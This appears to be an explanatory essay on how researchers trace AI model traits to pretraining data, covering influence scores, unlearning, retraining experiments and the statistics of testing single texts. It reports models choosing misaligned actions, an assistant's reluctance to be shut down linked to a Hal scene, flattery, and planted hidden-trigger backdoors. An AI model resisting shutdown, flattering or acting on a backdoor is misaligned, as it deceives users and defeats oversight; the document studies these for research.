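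For pretraining data, researchers usually have to start from estimates. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) divided Olmo 3's web data into 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as questions and answers about social life. They estimated the influence of about 5.7 million documents on four benchmarks and averaged the results within each category. Their attribution method, TrackStar, predicted only 4% of the variance when Quirke and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, so a single document's score would mean little. Averaging over 10,000 documents makes independent errors about 100 times smaller, but it does not remove errors that affect a whole category.

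Questions about social situations drew on literature, social life and customer support, while science questions and both tests of factual knowledge drew more on technical documentation. So the test of social-science knowledge was more like the science tests than the test of social reasoning.

Matlin and colleagues then checked the scores by unlearning, which means further training a model to get worse at predicting chosen documents. For social reasoning, unlearning the most influential documents on a topic reduced performance more than unlearning random documents on the same topic. The median difference was 1.6 percentage points, even though the random sets were five times larger, according to *Capabilibara*, the project's website. Evidence of this effect was weak for scientific knowledge and absent for social-science knowledge. For scientific reasoning, unlearning the influential documents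 reduced performance slightly less than unlearning random ones.

The comparison with random documents on the same topic is the best part of this design because it separates the effect of the chosen documents from that of their topic. But unlearning only imitates removal, and the study concerns abilities, which may have different sources from dispositions. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from every category regardless of its size, so the averages resemble enrichments, and a small category with a high average may contribute little in total. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), published by Ai2, which makes Olmo, warns against using the results as a recipe, for example by adding literature to improve social reasoning.

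The choice of test can also determine which category looks important. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scored the same training examples against held-out text from several fields. Early in training, the highest-scoring examples came disproportionately from the same field as the test text, especially when that field was science. If researchers measure flattery only in customer-service conversations, customer-service documents may rank highly because they resemble the test. They should measure the trait in several settings and check whether the same categories keep ranking highly.

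They should also measure other traits. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* examined 209 human traits and found that ordinary association studies and burden tests systematically favour different genes. It distinguishes how much a gene affects a trait (its importance) from how much it affects that trait compared with others (its specificity). NYU Langone's *Study Clarifies How Genetic Findings Should Be Used to Understand Disease* explains that evolution removes variants that severely disrupt genes with many functions, so burden tests tend to miss those genes.

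Evolution does not remove documents in this way, but the distinction between importance and specificity is still useful. One of Rosser and Lee's filters seemed to reduce a single trait, but the model trained on the filtered data had failed to become a proper assistant. Removing the documents that teach a model to converse at all will lower flattery, but this does not show that those documents are a specific source of flattery.

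### What happens when researchers vary the pretraining data?

Few experiments have changed one category of pretraining data and trained the model again from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* did this for text about AI, to test whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on text about AI systems that behave badly. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. For two others, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, that described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

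They then gave each model scenarios that offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Some scenarios came from articles and resembled situations in the synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks, and no synthetic documents covered them.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
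| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A category of text can therefore matter even when no single document in it does. Adding good examples had the largest effect, which extended to scenarios that the added documents did not cover. The effect also persisted after both models received identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model.

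The evidence about the text that was already in the data is weaker. The blocklist removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI along with the unfavourable, so it is unclear which kind was responsible for the drop from 45% to 31%. Random guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the unchanged model may have had little disposition to explain. Adding stories of misaligned AI had no effect on the model's choices in the textbook scenarios, and after post-training, the model trained on those stories behaved better than the unchanged one.

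Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, so the researchers used only one seed per condition. Their error bars cover variation in how the questions were worded but not variation between training runs. The evidence for the effect of good examples is stronger than for the other effects because it reappeared in models that received those examples at different stages.

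Such experiments take much less compute with one of those variants, in which the researchers added the good examples only during a final billion tokens of training. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, an extra billion tokens takes about 36 processor-hours, so running dozens of seeds would be feasible.

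Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue for intervening at the start of pretraining instead, because persona vectors form early. Both findings could be right if early documents build a model's characters and later ones affect which character the assistant adopts. In that case, a late test would miss the documents that built the character.

*Experiences Build Characters* (2026) shows how to compare many categories of text. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 3 8B separately on text from different fields, including law, medicine and literature, and compared the resulting models' personalities and abilities. They used the same number of tokens for every field, limited by the smallest collection, so differences in quantity could not explain the results. This design shows what each kind of text can do to an existing model, but measuring how much of the original model's personality came from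 a given kind would require retraining the model without it.

### Testing whether a famous text shaped a model

When Roger Grosse and colleagues looked for passages that influenced an assistant's reluctance to be shut down, the top result for their largest model was a scene with the computer Hal. This does not establish that the model learned the reluctance from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, however plausible that seems. The link between serotonin and depression also seemed plausible, but years of candidate-gene studies produced little that lasted. *Alignment Pretraining* did not test the idea about Hal either, because its blocklist removed documents about characters like him together with millions of others.

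A fair test starts with a written hypothesis. The researcher might predict that removing every copy, summary and long quotation of the Hal scene will lower the model's resistance to shutdown by at least two percentage points on a fixed set of 200 questions. Without a written hypothesis, the researcher can easily switch to another trait or scene after a disappointing result. A researcher who tests ten famous texts should also require a p-value below 0.005 for each, instead of 0.05.

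The removal needs two comparisons. Removing random documents of the same total length shows whether losing that much text of any kind matters. The second comparison removes matched documents, such as equally famous science-fiction scenes that have about as many copies in the data but no machine that fears being switched off. It shows whether this scene matters more than others of its kind. If removing the matched documents has the same effect as removing the scene, the source is the genre.

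Google DeepMind made this kind of comparison in its study of Gemini's doubts about the date. Replacing the answers that involved dates had a much larger effect than replacing the same number of random answers would have had. Answers to 2,327 prompts that involved being in a simulation were another plausible source, but replacing them did not have a much larger effect than random replacement would have had.

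Removing a candidate text also has to be repeated with many seeds. If d is the text's effect in standard deviations of the seed variation, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level takes:

total number of models = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Half of the models train with the text and half without it. By the formula, it takes 32 models to detect an effect of one standard deviation, 126 for half of one and about 3,100 for a tenth. An ordinary document from the earlier example, with an effect of 0.013, would take about 200,000. Testing one document named in advance takes far fewer models than searching all 25,000, but it is still impractical unless the text has an unusually large effect. If someone reports such a result from three or four training runs, either the text has an exceptionally large effect or the result is due to chance.

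Pairing the runs can reduce the noise. *LoRIF* used the same starting weights and data order for models trained with and without an example. The researchers also chose the 50 examples at random before calculating any influence scores, so they could not favour examples on which their method did well.

Influence rankings often differ between models, so a claim about language models in general requires testing several different models, while repeated runs of a single model are enough for a claim about that model.

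### Predicting a trait without finding its causes

A developer choosing between two datasets may only need to know which one will make the model flatter more. Polygenic scores predict height without identifying causal variants, and persona vectors can similarly predict how a dataset will shift a model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) makes such predictions without training the model, by adding features of the training data to its activations. It compares these predictions with those from keyword searches, a language model's judgement and random features. These baselines are useful because a complicated score has little value if a keyword search predicts just as well.

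Goodfire has also developed a method it calls predictive data debugging, which is used before a full training run to forecast which traits preference training will strengthen. According to Ai2, Goodfire then tested whether the forecasts could help trace a known problem to its source and reveal changes nobody had thought to look for.

Prediction works well when a trait has many small causes, because errors in individual scores tend to average out over a large dataset. It also takes far less compute than retraining a model 1.6 million times. But scores can become unreliable on unfamiliar data without warning, as the fastest scores in *Concept Influence* did with mathematical errors. In *From Data to Behavior*, the best strength for the added features depends on the model and the task, so a setting that works for one model may give poor forecasts for another.

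A developer also can't tell from a good forecast what to change. Suppose datasets full of apologies score high and do produce flattering models. The apologies may cause the flattery, or one flattering model may have written all the answers. Deleting apologies would help only in the first case. A developer can rely on the forecast to reject the dataset, but needs an experiment to find out how to repair it.

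### Why large effects are still worth looking for

A few documents or datasets may still have large effects, especially if someone planted them. *Concept Influence* reports that one of its methods could find the examples that taught a model to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and that this required no prior knowledge of the trigger.

Large effects also take the fewest retrainings to find. Detecting a document that accounts for 5% of the variation between models takes about 600 retrainings, even at the strict threshold for 25,000 tests. A strong source can also be informative when it explains only a small part of a trait, as rare mutations were for schizophrenia. A small dataset that strongly increases flattery might help researchers find the persona feature through which thousands of weaker documents act.

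Repeated halving is one practical way to search. The researcher removes each half of the data in turn, keeps the half whose removal weakens the trait, and divides it again. If one document out of 25,000 is responsible, about 15 rounds will find it. If thousands of documents contribute equally, the effect of removing a piece halves with every round, and the number of models needed to detect it quadruples. The search soon requires more models than the researcher can train, but by then there is good evidence that no single document dominates.

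Sometimes removing either half of the data will leave the trait in place, so each half is enough to produce it. The researcher can then keep dividing to find the smallest part that still produces the trait. If even a small random part is enough, the documents are probably interchangeable, or the model had the trait before this stage of training. It would then make more sense to search an earlier stage, or to replace answers instead of deleting them.
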